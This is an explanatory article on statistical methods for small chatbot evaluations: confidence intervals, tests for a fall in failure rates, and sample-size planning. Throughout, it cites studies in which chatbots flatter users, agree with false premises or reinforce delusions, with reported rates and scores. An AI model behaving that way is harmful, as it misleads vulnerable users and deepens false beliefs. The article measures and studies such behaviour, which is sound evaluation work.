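# Whether small evaluations of conversational models can support claims of large improvement

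## What a small conversational evaluation measures and what the claim asserts

A conversational evaluation tests how a chatbot behaves in dialogue. Developers and researchers use these tests to learn how often a language model does something unwanted, such as flattering its user, agreeing with a false statement or reinforcing a delusion. Many of the tests are small. A team may compare a few dozen replies from before a change to the model with a few dozen from after it, then announce that failures fell by half or by two thirds. That claim can mean several things, and the same replies may be ample evidence for one meaning and almost none for another.

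### The parts of the evaluation

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines an evaluation as an input to an AI system together with logic for grading the output. A line of text and a check for the right word may be enough for a question with a known answer, but a dialogue requires a more complex evaluation.

A small conversational evaluation starts from a scenario, which fixes who the user is, what they believe or want, and how the conversation opens. The user's messages can be scripted, as in *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025), where each scenario is a series of twelve messages that begins with loneliness or curiosity, moves on to a delusion and ends with a request that could lead to harm. A script puts every model under the same pressure, but it cannot react to the model's replies.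 The alternative is to have a second language model play the user. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instructed this second model to be a confidently mistaken person who brings a new argument in every message and never concedes. A simulated user can react to replies, but no two conversations run quite alike, and the second model may slip out of its role. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the best of the models tested kept fully to an assigned persona in 84.7% of tasks.

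An exchange is one user message and the model's reply, and a conversation is a series of exchanges in which each reply depends on what came before. A second language model, called a model judge, scores the replies against written criteria. Model judges make errors, so careful teams compare some of the scores with human ones. The failure rate is the share of exchanges that the judge marks as showing the unwanted behaviour.

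A measured failure rate depends on how the criteria define failure. Tang and colleagues' judge scores each reply from 4, where the chatbot holds the correct position and explicitly rejects the user's premise, down to 0, where it asserts the false premise in its own voice as a general truth. Only a 0 counts as a failure, so a reply that mostly agrees with the user and buries the correction gets a 1 and passes. This keeps doubtful cases out of the count, but a stricter threshold applied to the same transcripts could only have raised the rates. Tang and colleagues also count whole conversations, each of which fails as soon as one reply scores 0, so their percentages are not comparable with a failure rate per exchange.

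### Why the samples are small

Scenarios that need expert knowledge are slow to write. A single clinician wrote and validated all sixteen scenarios in Au Yeung and colleagues' study. These are eight stories, each in two versions, one where the delusions and harmful intent are open and one where they are veiled. Testing eight models on them produced 1,536 exchanges, but the result for any one model rests on sixteen conversations.

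Long conversations also take a lot of computation. Tang and colleagues let theirs run for up to 25 exchanges, and both the chatbot and the simulated user had to process the whole dialogue again at every step, so each exchange took more computation than the last. Their budget covered 100 questions with a false premise and 100 with a hidden stereotype.

Testing a conversational product as people ordinarily use it takes extra labour. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT through its ordinary chat page, so research assistants copied messages by hand between the simulated user and the page and graded each reply as they went. The team used fourteen opening messages and ran each conversation for twenty exchanges, testing two models through both the chat page and the API (the interface through which other software calls a model). This produced 56 conversations,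 fourteen for each combination of model and route. The researchers acknowledge that so few conversations limit their statistical power, which is the probability that a test detects an improvement of a given size if it exists.

Teams at an early stage of development have a further reason to keep their evaluations small. Anthropic advises them to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks from real failures, reasoning that early changes tend to have large effects and that small samples are enough when effects are large. This seems right for an engineer deciding whether to keep a change, since detecting a large change takes less data than measuring its size. But the same reasoning is close to circular as a defence of a published figure, because it assumes a large effect when readers want the figure as evidence of how large the effect was.

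Some evaluations of this kind are large. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of false medical claims, used a model to judge 1.2 million trials, and *FIGS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots give in to emotional pressure, used 500 scenarios drafted by a language model. But a large total can still leave few conversations for each measure. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) report 48,540 conversations with ten models. These cover 809 separate measures of behaviour, which works out at six conversations for each measure and model. A claim about one model and one behaviour would therefore rest on fewer conversations than the clinician's set of sixteen.

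### An invented example

In a fictitious example, a company finds that its chatbot agrees too often with users' false claims. It runs eight conversations of five exchanges each, and a model judge marks 12 of the 40 exchanges as failures. The company rewrites the chatbot's instructions and runs another eight conversations of the same length, and the judge marks 4 of the 40 exchanges as failures. The company announces a 67% reduction in failures.

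The first 40 exchanges are the baseline, the version or period against which improvement is measured. The failure rate fell from 30% in the baseline to 10% in the second set. The absolute reduction is the old rate minus the new one, or 20 percentage points. The relative reduction is the absolute reduction divided by the old rate, 20/30, or 67%. Both figures are correct, but the relative one sounds bigger and leaves out the counts. A drop from three failures to one, in sets of equal size, would also be a 67% reduction.

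A result of this size is plausible. When Kirgis and colleagues tested models through the chat interface, human graders noted negative behaviours such as flattery and the reinforcement of delusions, and weighted each from 1 to 3 by its strength. The weighted total averaged 7.40 per exchange for ChatGPT-4o and 2.26 for ChatGPT-5, about 69% lower, across fourteen conversations with each model.

### Sample, true rate and two kinds of error

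A sample is the set of exchanges a team collected. The true rate, which nobody observes directly, is the failure rate the same chatbot would show over an endless supply of exchanges with the same kinds of scenarios and users and the same definition of failure.

Sampling error is the gap between the two that arises by chance, partly from which scenarios the team picked and partly from which replies the model gave. Evaluators often overlook the second source and treat a language model as if the same input always produced the same output. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* criticises this habit, since outputs vary with the random choice of words and even with the hardware. Suppose the invented chatbot had a true failure rate of 20% and the new instructions did nothing. A set of 40 exchanges would then contain 8 failures on average. But about one set in eleven would contain 12 or more, and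 about one in thirteen would contain 4 or fewer, even if every exchange were independent of the others. Getting 12 or more failures before the new instructions and 4 or fewer after them is much less likely, so luck explains the pair of results less well than it explains either result alone.

Bias is error in a consistent direction, and adding more exchanges does not reduce it. If the judge overlooks polite capitulations, or the simulated user gives up sooner than real people do, an estimate from 4,000 exchanges will be more precise than one from 40 but just as biased.

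A confidence interval is a range around the observed figure, calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. Arawjo (2026) explains in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that if a team repeated the same sampling 100 times, about 95 of the resulting intervals would contain the true value. Many AI laboratories instead draw error bars of one standard error on each side. A standard error measures how much the result would vary between repetitions, and bars of that width capture the true value only about 68% of the time. Neither kind of bar accounts for bias.

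### Four claims in one percentage

"Failures fell by 67%" may mean only that the rate fell in the 80 scored replies. The tally is enough to establish this, provided that the judge applied the criteria to both sets in the same way and did not make too many mistakes. Sampling error is irrelevant because the claim covers only the sample. However, the claim is of little use for predicting how the chatbot will behave in future conversations.

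Most readers will understand the announcement to mean that the chatbot's *true rate* fell. To support that, the company has to show that chance alone would seldom produce a gap as wide as 12 against 4. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for AI tests in general in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST. As the trade news site ExecutiveGov summarizes it, benchmark accuracy measures performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy estimates performance across a broader population of similar ones. A calculation alone can't justify generalizing from the fixed set to the population, because the test items also have to represent the others. Kirgis and colleagues caution that the large differences they observed may not hold across diverse scenarios. In open-ended intellectual conversations,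 which made up a small part of their fourteen openers, ChatGPT-5 behaved much more like ChatGPT-4o.

The claim that the true rate fell *by a large amount* is stronger still. Data that rule out "no change" can still be consistent with a modest change. Suppose the true rate was 25% before the new instructions and 15% after them, which is a real improvement and a relative reduction of 40%. Two sets of 40 independent exchanges would still show a gap of eight failures or more roughly one time in six, and the company could then publish the same kind of headline. To support the word "large", the company should decide beforehand how big a reduction counts as large, then show that even the smallest reduction reasonably compatible with the data is at least that big.

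Users care whether failures fell *in real use*. Showing this requires all of the evidence above and some reason to think that the test conversations resemble the ones people have. Results can depend on how the model is accessed. When Kirgis and colleagues reached the same two ChatGPT models through the API, the average fell from 12.70 to 1.95, a reduction of about 85%, compared with 69% on the chat page. Results can also depend on the length of the conversation. In Tang and colleagues' test with stereotype questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had no failures within five exchanges, but by the twenty-fifth it had failed in 20% of the conversations. This count is cumulative, so it could not have fallen, but the size of the rise matters because a company that stopped every conversation after five exchanges, as in the invented example, would have found no failures.

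### How often published evaluations report uncertainty

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the best count of how many benchmark papers use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review started from 46,114 articles in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Keyword and automated screening narrowed these down, and 29 expert reviewers went through what remained. The review covers 445 articles, each of which introduced a new benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) or substantially changed an old one. Of these, 16.0% used such estimates or tests. This criterion is lenient, since a paper with error bars and no test would meet it.

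Random sampling from a defined range of tasks is the simplest basis for a conclusion about a true rate, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks in the review chose any of their items this way. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers report the sample size, justify the statistical power and give an uncertainty estimate for every main score.

The 16% figure does not apply directly to chatbot tests with a few dozen exchanges, because the articles date from 2024 or earlier, only about one in six used a model judge, even in part, and the review excludes benchmarks that company laboratories release without peer review. But there is little reason to expect better practice in the small tests. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found virtually no guidance on which intervals and tests suit evaluations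 with fewer than 100 items. When Arawjo wrote, industry tools for running such evaluations, including Weave and promptfoo, offered no measure of uncertainty.

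## What one failure rate from tens of exchanges can tell

A failure rate from 40 exchanges is an estimate, and the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere in a wide range. The simplest way to calculate that range assumes that the exchanges are independent and that the judge is always correct. Neither assumption quite fits the invented company, whose 40 exchanges came from eight conversations. Dropping these assumptions usually adds uncertainty, so the ranges calculated with them are close to the narrowest the company could defend.

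### The textbook interval and where it breaks

Suppose k of n exchanges fail, so that the observed failure rate is r = k/n. The textbook standard error is

√(r(1 − r)/n)

and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below r to 1.96 above it. The multiplier comes from the central limit theorem, which implies that averages of many independent scores scatter around the true value in a bell-shaped normal curve. About 95% of such a curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this calculation for evaluations of language models.

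For 12 failures in 40 exchanges, the standard error is 7.2 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval runs from 15.8% to 44.2%. For 4 failures in 40, the standard error is 4.7 points and the interval runs from 0.7% to 19.3%.

The formula works poorly when failures are few because it estimates the spread from the observed rate. With no failures in 40 exchanges, r and the standard error are both 0, so the interval shrinks to a single point, even though 40 exchanges can't prove that the chatbot never fails. With one, two or three failures, the lower limit falls below zero, which is impossible for a failure rate. Three failures, for example, give an interval from −0.7% to 15.7%.

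Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults in real benchmark results. One benchmark has 20 tasks in which a model must spell strings of letters by calling 26 tools, one for each letter. Another has 15 problems from a mathematics competition. These benchmarks score success, so the error bar also has zero width at the top of the scale, when a model solves every problem.

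These oddities arise because the textbook method works poorly when failures are rare. If the true failure rate were 2%, about 45% of sets of 40 exchanges would contain no failures, and the method would give each of those sets an interval containing only zero. Its 95% intervals would then include the true rate only about 55% of the time. The method is least reliable near zero, where the failure rates that developers most want to publish lie.

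### Three better intervals

Wilson's score interval, which dates from 1927, repairs the formula with a small change. For each candidate true rate p, the analyst works out the standard error from p instead of r, and keeps p if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. With z = 1.96, the condition is |r − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n). Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the limits of the interval:

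(k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

Since z²/2 is about 1.92, the centre of the interval is the failure rate after adding roughly two failures and two passes to the data. For 12 of 40, the centre is 13.92/43.84, or 31.8%, and the interval runs from 18.1% to 45.4%. For 4 of 40, the centre is 13.5% and the interval runs from 4.0% to 23.1%. Thulin, in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), credits Agresti and Coull with a shortcut, which is to add two failures and two passes and then use the textbook formula. This turns 4 of 40 into 6 of 44 and gives an interval from 3.5% to 23.8%.

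The Clopper-Pearson interval dispenses with the normal curve and uses exact probabilities. Its lower limit is the true rate at which k *or more* failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which k *or fewer* would. Software finds both limits from the Beta distribution, a family of probability curves over the values from 0 to 1. If B(q; a, b) is the point below which a share q of the Beta(a, b) curve lies, the limits are

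B(0.025; k, n − k + 1) and B(0.975; k + 1, n − k)

with the lower limit set to 0 when there are no failures and the upper limit to 1 when every exchange fails. The method guarantees coverage of at least 95% whatever the true rate is, coverage being the share of repeated studies in which the interval contains the true value.

A Bayesian analyst would start from a prior, a distribution that expresses what is known before the data arrive. The uniform prior treats every true rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After k failures in n exchanges it becomes a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution, and the middle 95% of that distribution runs from

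B(0.025; k + 1, n − k + 1) to B(0.975; k + 1, n − k + 1)

Statisticians call this a credible interval. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside it. As Bowyer and colleagues point out, people often read an ordinary confidence interval the same way, although its 95% describes how the method performs over many repetitions.

| Method | 0 of 40 fail | 4 of 40 fail | 12 of 40 fail |
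|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0% to 0% | 0.7% to 19.3% | 15.8% to 44.2% |
| Wilson | 0% to 8.8% | 4.0% to 23.1% | 18.1% to 45.4% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 8.8% | 2.8% to 23.7% | 16.6% to 46.5% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 0.1% to 8.6% | 4.1% to 23.1% | 18.1% to 45.5% |

With 12 failures, the choice of method for calculating the interval barely matters. With 4, the textbook method puts the upper limit about four percentage points too low, and with none, its interval is useless.

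*Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) argues for judging a margin of error against the size of the proportion. By that standard, the company's second result is much less precise than its first, even though its Wilson interval extends 9.5 points on each side instead of 13.7. Its margin is 95% of the observed rate, against 46% for the first, and the true rate could be less than half the reported 10% or more than double it. This matters for the company's headline because a relative reduction is calculated from a ratio of rates. More data would narrow the interval slowly. At the same rate, four times as many exchanges would mean 16 failures in 160, and the interval would still run from 6.2% to 15.6%.

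### What zero failures can establish

If the second set had contained no failures, the company would have announced a 100% reduction, and readers might have concluded that the problem was gone.

If the true failure rate is p, one exchange passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent exchanges all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An upper bound for p is the rate at which this probability drops to 5%, because at any higher rate a clean set would be rarer still. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

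p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which for 40 exchanges is 7.2%. A chatbot that still failed in 7.2% of exchanges would therefore produce a clean set of 40 one time in twenty. This is the Clopper-Pearson upper limit with the whole 5% error allowance on one side. The table above has 8.8% because a two-sided interval reserves half of the allowance for a lower limit, which a clean result doesn't need.

The *rule of three* is a shortcut for the same bound. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

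| Exchanges, none failing | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The rule can also be used to plan how many exchanges to test. A company that wants to claim its chatbot fails in fewer than 1% of exchanges needs about 300 exchanges without a failure, and about 3,000 to claim fewer than 0.1%. A single failure can upset these plans. In a test of 40 exchanges, for example, one failure raises the exact upper bound on the failure rate from 7.2% to 11.3%.

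The bound applies only to the conditions tested. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, did not fail in the first five exchanges of Tang and colleagues' stereotype test. The test had one conversation for each of 100 questions, so the rule of three puts the model's true rate of failure within five exchanges at no more than about 3%. That bound does not cover longer conversations, in which the model did fail.

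Wilson's method is a poor choice for a one-sided bound. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) observes that its coverage looks better for two-sided intervals than for one-sided bounds. For 0 failures in 40 exchanges, the one-sided version uses a multiplier of 1.645 and gives an upper bound of 6.3%. But if the true rate were 6.4%, 40 exchanges would produce no failures about 7% of the time, so the bound would be wrong more often than the intended 5%. A claim that "the failure rate is below X" should rest on the exact bound.

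### How often the intervals are right

Simulations let researchers count how often an interval contains the true rate, because they set that rate themselves. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). Even at 100 items, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. The coverage of the Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to the stated level even in the smallest datasets. Widening the textbook interval with a larger multiplier would not fix it, because it was already wider than it needed to be for the coverage it achieved.

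This simulation may favour the Beta interval, since the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that the interval takes as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues checked this by repeating the exercise with true rates clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%. The Beta intervals were then too wide in small datasets, though the problem faded quickly as the data grew. An interval that is too wide is overly cautious, which is a better error than overconfidence when a company is announcing an improvement.

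Arawjo set a harder test, with twelve true pass rates from 2% to 98%. Seven of the twelve lie within ten points of one end of the scale, where the textbook formula struggles. Each combination of method, rate and sample size had 2,000 simulated datasets. Coverage of nominal 95% intervals, averaged over the pass rates, was as follows:

| Items | Textbook | Bootstrap | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 69.4% | 95.6% |
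| 30 | 80.3% | 79.7% | 95.9% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 87.8% | 95.2% |
| 80 | 90.1% | 90.4% | 96.0% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 94.6% |

The textbook interval's coverage at 100 items is lower than in Bowyer and colleagues' study, presumably because extreme rates make up more of the test. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) reports a consistent result from an older simulation, in which the textbook interval's coverage averaged 85.1% at 20 items and fell close to zero for the most extreme rates.

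The textbook method did better on real benchmark results. Arawjo also drew small random samples from large benchmarks and treated the average over the full benchmark as the true value. Textbook coverage rose from 84.9% at 15 items to 94.9% at 100, while Wilson's stayed around 96%. The size of the textbook shortfall thus depends heavily on how close the true rates are to 0 or 100%, but the method fell short in both tests at 15 to 50 items.

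For pass/fail scores on fewer than 100 items, Arawjo recommends Wilson. The Jeffreys interval, a Beta interval whose prior gives more weight to extreme rates, did about as well, and Arawjo passed over it mainly to keep to one school of statistics. Clopper-Pearson covered the true rate 97.6% of the time on average, but its intervals were about 10% wider than Wilson's. For particle physicists estimating how often a detector registers a particle, *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) recommends Clopper-Pearson only where caution is essential and Wilson otherwise. It also criticizes Bayesian intervals because, for some combinations of rate and sample size, they never contain the true value. For example, the uniform-prior interval in the table never contains a true failure rate of exactly zero, because its lower limit is always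 above zero.

Wilson's interval also has lower coverage at some combinations of pass rate and sample size, falling to 90.8% in the worst one Arawjo tried. That is acceptable compared with the textbook method's worst case of 16.6% in the same simulations. Some unevenness in coverage is unavoidable because failures come in whole numbers, as *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) explains. A test with 40 exchanges has only 41 possible results and therefore 41 possible intervals, so coverage jumps whenever the true rate crosses the end of one of them.

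### Why the bootstrap does not help

The bootstrap is a way to get an interval without a formula. The analyst draws 40 scores at random from the 40 observed ones, putting each back before drawing the next, and computes the failure rate of this set. The analyst repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the rates as the interval. The method works for many kinds of statistic, and Miller notes that it is common practice in evaluation software, including OpenAI's.

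At small sample sizes the bootstrap has the same worst fault as the textbook formula, because it can only resample outcomes that were observed. If none of the 40 exchanges failed, none of the artificial sets will contain a failure, and the interval again has no width. With 4 failures in 40, the basic version of the method gives 2.5% to 20%, and its upper limit is about three points below Wilson's. In the coverage table above, the bootstrap and the textbook formula fail in almost the same way.

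The four more elaborate versions that Arawjo tried on pass/fail scores did not solve the problem, with average coverage between 74.5% and 84.9%. One of them, the *smooth bootstrap*, which adds a little random noise to each artificial set, held its stated level for graded scores such as ratings from 1 to 5. But Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for samples below 100, and a failure rate doesn't need one because Wilson's formula takes a single line.

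Arawjo's software, evalstats, also does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 items. The cutoff is partly a convention, which Arawjo describes as loosely informed by simulations. In those simulations, tests had the most difficulty limiting false alarms while still detecting real effects at 15 items. The results for a single rate give no sign that Wilson's interval stops working below the cutoff, and Bowyer and colleagues found it reliable with as few as three items. The interval just becomes too wide to be very useful. Three failures in ten exchanges, the same 30% as the company's baseline, would be compatible with any true rate from 11% to 60%.

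### Large samples

Miller defends the textbook formula, arguing that the central limit theorem applies to any evaluation with "a large number of questions" and that the bootstrap is usually unnecessary for such evaluations. The paper's examples include benchmarks of 5,000 and 2,500 questions. At those sizes, the argument holds for all but the most extreme rates. With 300 failures in 1,000 exchanges, the textbook interval runs from 27.2% to 32.8% and Wilson's from 27.2% to 32.9%.

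Bowyer and colleagues accept that the formula works for benchmarks with thousands of items, but they argue that it is hard to say in advance how many items are enough, and that the better methods are just as easy to apply and perform no worse in large samples. This seems right, especially for rare failures, because even a large number of exchanges may contain very few of them. With 3 failures in 3,000 exchanges, the textbook interval still extends below zero, from −0.01% to 0.21%, while Wilson's runs from 0.03% to 0.29%.

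## Testing whether the failure rate fell, and by how much

The Wilson intervals for the company's two failure rates overlap, and a true rate of 20% would fit either set. As Arawjo warns, reading overlapping error bars by eye does not show whether the rate fell. If the rate did not change, luck would have to explain both results at once, so the comparison needs its own calculation. The simplest calculations again assume independent exchanges and a judge that makes no mistakes.

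### Separate exchanges before and after

Suppose the company used different user messages in the two sets of 40 exchanges. Fisher's exact test starts from the hypothesis that the new instructions had no effect. The 80 exchanges would then contain 16 failures with either the old or the new instructions, and only chance would decide how many fell into each set. One set or the other would get 12 or more failures 4.8% of the time.

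That figure, 0.048, is the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this wide if the instructions had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the instructions had no effect, which also depends on how plausible an improvement was before the test.

The company's result only just passes Fisher's test. If the judge had marked 5 failures after the change instead of 4, the p-value would be 0.099. Bowyer and colleagues describe the test as overly conservative in small samples, and the ordinary test based on the normal curve gives 0.025 for the company's actual data. Both tests provide evidence of some improvement, but neither measures its size.

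For that, the company needs an interval for the difference. Newcombe's method, published in 1998, builds one from the two Wilson intervals. If r₁ and r₂ are the observed rates before and after, with Wilson limits L₁ to U₁ and L₂ to U₂, the limits for the reduction are

lower: (r₁ − r₂) − √((r₁ − L₁)² + (U₂ − r₂)²)

upper: (r₁ − r₂) + √((U₁ − r₁)² + (r₂ − L₂)²)

The reduction is smallest if the true old rate was lower than the observed one and the true new rate is higher, so the lower limit uses the distances in those directions. The method adds the squares of the distances because the two errors are independent and rarely reach their extremes together. The company's estimated absolute reduction is 20 percentage points, with an interval from 2.3 to 36.6. Bowyer and colleagues consider Newcombe's method better than the textbook formula for small samples, but they note that standard software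 libraries don't include it.

The headline was a relative reduction, which needs an interval for the ratio of the two rates. Ratios are lopsided, since they cannot go below 0 but can rise far above 1, so the usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio. With k₁ failures in n₁ exchanges before and k₂ in n₂ after, the standard error of ln(r₂/r₁) is approximately

√(1/k₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/k₂ − 1/n₂)

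which for the company is √(1/12 − 1/40 + 1/4 − 1/40), or 0.53. Going 1.96 standard errors each way from ln(1/3) and converting back gives a ratio between 0.12 and 0.95. The relative reduction could therefore be anywhere from about 5% to 88%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the term 1/4. The second set contains just four failures, and a ratio can't be much more precise than the smaller of the two counts behind it. The formula is only approximate with counts this low, and it breaks down completely when one of them is zero.

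Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian comparison, which directly estimates the probability that the failure rate fell by a given amount. It draws thousands of pairs of plausible true rates, one from each rate's Beta distribution, and counts the pairs that show such a fall. With uniform priors, the probability that the company's true failure rate fell at all is 98.6%, but the probability that it at least halved is only about 74%. Even these probabilities may be too high, because a uniform prior treats very large changes as no less plausible than small ones. Someone who knows that most rewrites of a chatbot's instructions do little would start from a more sceptical prior and end with lower probabilities.

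### The same prompts before and after

The company could instead have sent the same 40 user messages to both versions and compared the two replies to each message. This is straightforward when the user's messages come from a script. With a simulated user, the two conversations diverge after the opening, so a reply late in one has no true counterpart in the other.

McNemar's test is the standard test for paired pass/fail scores. It uses only the *discordant* pairs, where one version fails and the other passes, because messages on which both fail or both pass don't show which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favor either one. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with one of Meta's Llama models, describes the exact form of the test. This form treats the discordant pairs as tosses of a fair coin and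 calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

Totals of 12 and 4 failures are compatible with several patterns:

| Fail in both | Fail only before | Fail only after | Exact p | Mid-p | Interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 5.5 to 32.6 points |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 3.9 to 34.2 points |
| 0 | 12 | 4 | 0.077 | 0.049 | 0.1 to 38.0 points |

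The failure rates are 30% and 10% in every row, but the strength of the evidence differs. In the top row, the new instructions fixed eight replies and broke none. In the bottom row, they fixed twelve and broke four, which looks more like failures moving from some replies to others. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a company publishes only the two rates.

The mid-p column comes from a less cautious variant of the test, which counts only half the probability of a split exactly as uneven as the observed one. Arawjo recommends it for small pass/fail evaluations. With a split of 12 and 4, the result is significant under mid-p but not under the exact test. This is a good reason for the company to choose its test before seeing the data, and for readers not to make much of either result.

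Miller gives the general argument for pairing. The variance of the difference between two average scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. If both versions tend to score low on the same prompts, the covariance is positive and the comparison becomes more precise without extra data. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance and expects it even between unrelated models. Scores from two versions of one chatbot that differ only in their instructions should be well correlated. For a correlation of 0.5, Miller says the variance falls by a third, but this seems to be a slip, because the formula in the same paper gives a half.

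Pairing does not always reduce the variance. In the table's middle row, the correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.33, and pairing cuts the variance by 30%. In the bottom row, no prompt fails twice, the correlation is about −0.22, and the variance is 20% higher than for separate samples. Bowyer and colleagues also note that negative correlation can increase the variance. The paired analysis is still the right one in such a case because the unpaired analysis would understate the uncertainty.

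Researchers disagree somewhat about which interval to use for paired data. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval, which simulates many combinations of two true rates and a correlation and weights each combination by how well it explains the observed pairs. In their simulations, it held its stated coverage in small samples where the alternatives fell well short, but those alternatives were versions of the textbook formula and the bootstrap. Arawjo also tested the Bonett-Price interval, which adds one imaginary pair to each discordant group and then applies the textbook formula for paired data. The last column of the table uses this method.

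The two intervals performed similarly when averaged over Arawjo's simulations. Bonett-Price contained the true difference 97.9% of the time and the Bayesian interval 97.4%, with lowest coverage of 91.7% and 89.0%, respectively. When there was no true difference, the false positive rate was 1.2% for Bonett-Price and 2.3% for the Bayesian interval, both well under the permitted 5%. The Bayesian interval detected 24.4% of real differences, compared with 20.4% for Bonett-Price.

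Arawjo prefers the Bonett-Price interval for its worst-case coverage, fewer false alarms and speed. The worst-case comparison is weak evidence because each case used only 300 simulated datasets, which leaves its coverage figure uncertain by nearly two percentage points. Otherwise, Bonett-Price is more cautious but less sensitive. Caution seems better for a company announcing its own improvement, but either interval is defensible, and a claim that holds under only one of them is too fragile to publish as a large improvement.

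Pairing cannot make up for having too few discordant pairs. With five or fewer, the exact p-value is above 0.05 even if they all go the same way. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, calculates that with nine discordant pairs, the test has 80% power only if 91% would go the same way in the long run. *Qistas* raised its refusal test from 30 pairs to 50 because 30 could detect only flagrant one-sidedness, and it reports no test for groups of fewer than 25 pairs.

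The smallest gap that a paired test can reliably detect therefore depends on how often the versions disagree. With 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, it is about 2.8 × √(d/n), where n is the number of prompts and d is the share on which the versions disagree. For 40 prompts with disagreement on a quarter of them, as in the middle row, this comes to 22 points, slightly more than the company's observed reduction. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, applies the same reasoning with a stricter 1% threshold. It has about 26 items per language, so if two systems disagreed on a quarter of them, the gap would have to be about 34 points to be reliably detected. The benchmark therefore does not rank systems within a single language.

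A gain of a given size is easier to distinguish from chance when the two versions disagree on fewer items. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about long videos, reports a gain of 3.5 points from one technique and 3.0 from another. The smaller gain was stronger evidence of improvement because the versions being compared disagreed on far fewer items.

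### How many exchanges a comparison needs

Before running the test, a company can calculate the sample size it needs. Suppose the true failure rates are p₁ for the old version and p₂ for the new version, with n separate exchanges per version, and let p̄ be the average of the two rates.

If nothing had changed and both rates were p̄, the observed difference would vary around zero with a standard error of √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n). The result is significant when the difference exceeds 1.96 of these standard errors. In reality the observed difference varies around p₁ − p₂, with a standard error of √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n). For it to clear the threshold 80% of the time, the threshold must lie 0.84 of these standard errors below p₁ − p₂, since 80% of a normal curve lies above that point. The true difference must therefore equal the two distances added together:

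p₁ − p₂ = 1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n) + 0.84√((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n)

Solving for n gives

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

| True failure rates | Relative reduction | Exchanges per version |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 10% | 67% | about 62 |
| 30% to 15% | 50% | about 121 |
| 30% to 20% | 33% | about 293 |
| 10% to 5% | 50% | about 435 |
| 2% to 1% | 50% | about 2,300 |

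Because the difference is squared in the denominator, small improvements take many more exchanges to detect. Cutting the improvement from 20 points to 10 raises the required number almost fivefold. The table also shows that detecting a halving of the failure rate takes 121 exchanges per version for a chatbot that fails 30% of the time, and about 2,300 for one that fails 2% of the time. As a product gets safer, a test of fixed size therefore becomes less able to detect another halving.

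The company's 40 exchanges per version are too few even for the most favourable row. If the true rates were 30% and 10%, the ordinary test would find a significant difference only about 61% of the time. With Fisher's stricter test, the chance is closer to one half, and reaching 80% power requires about 72 exchanges per version instead of 62.

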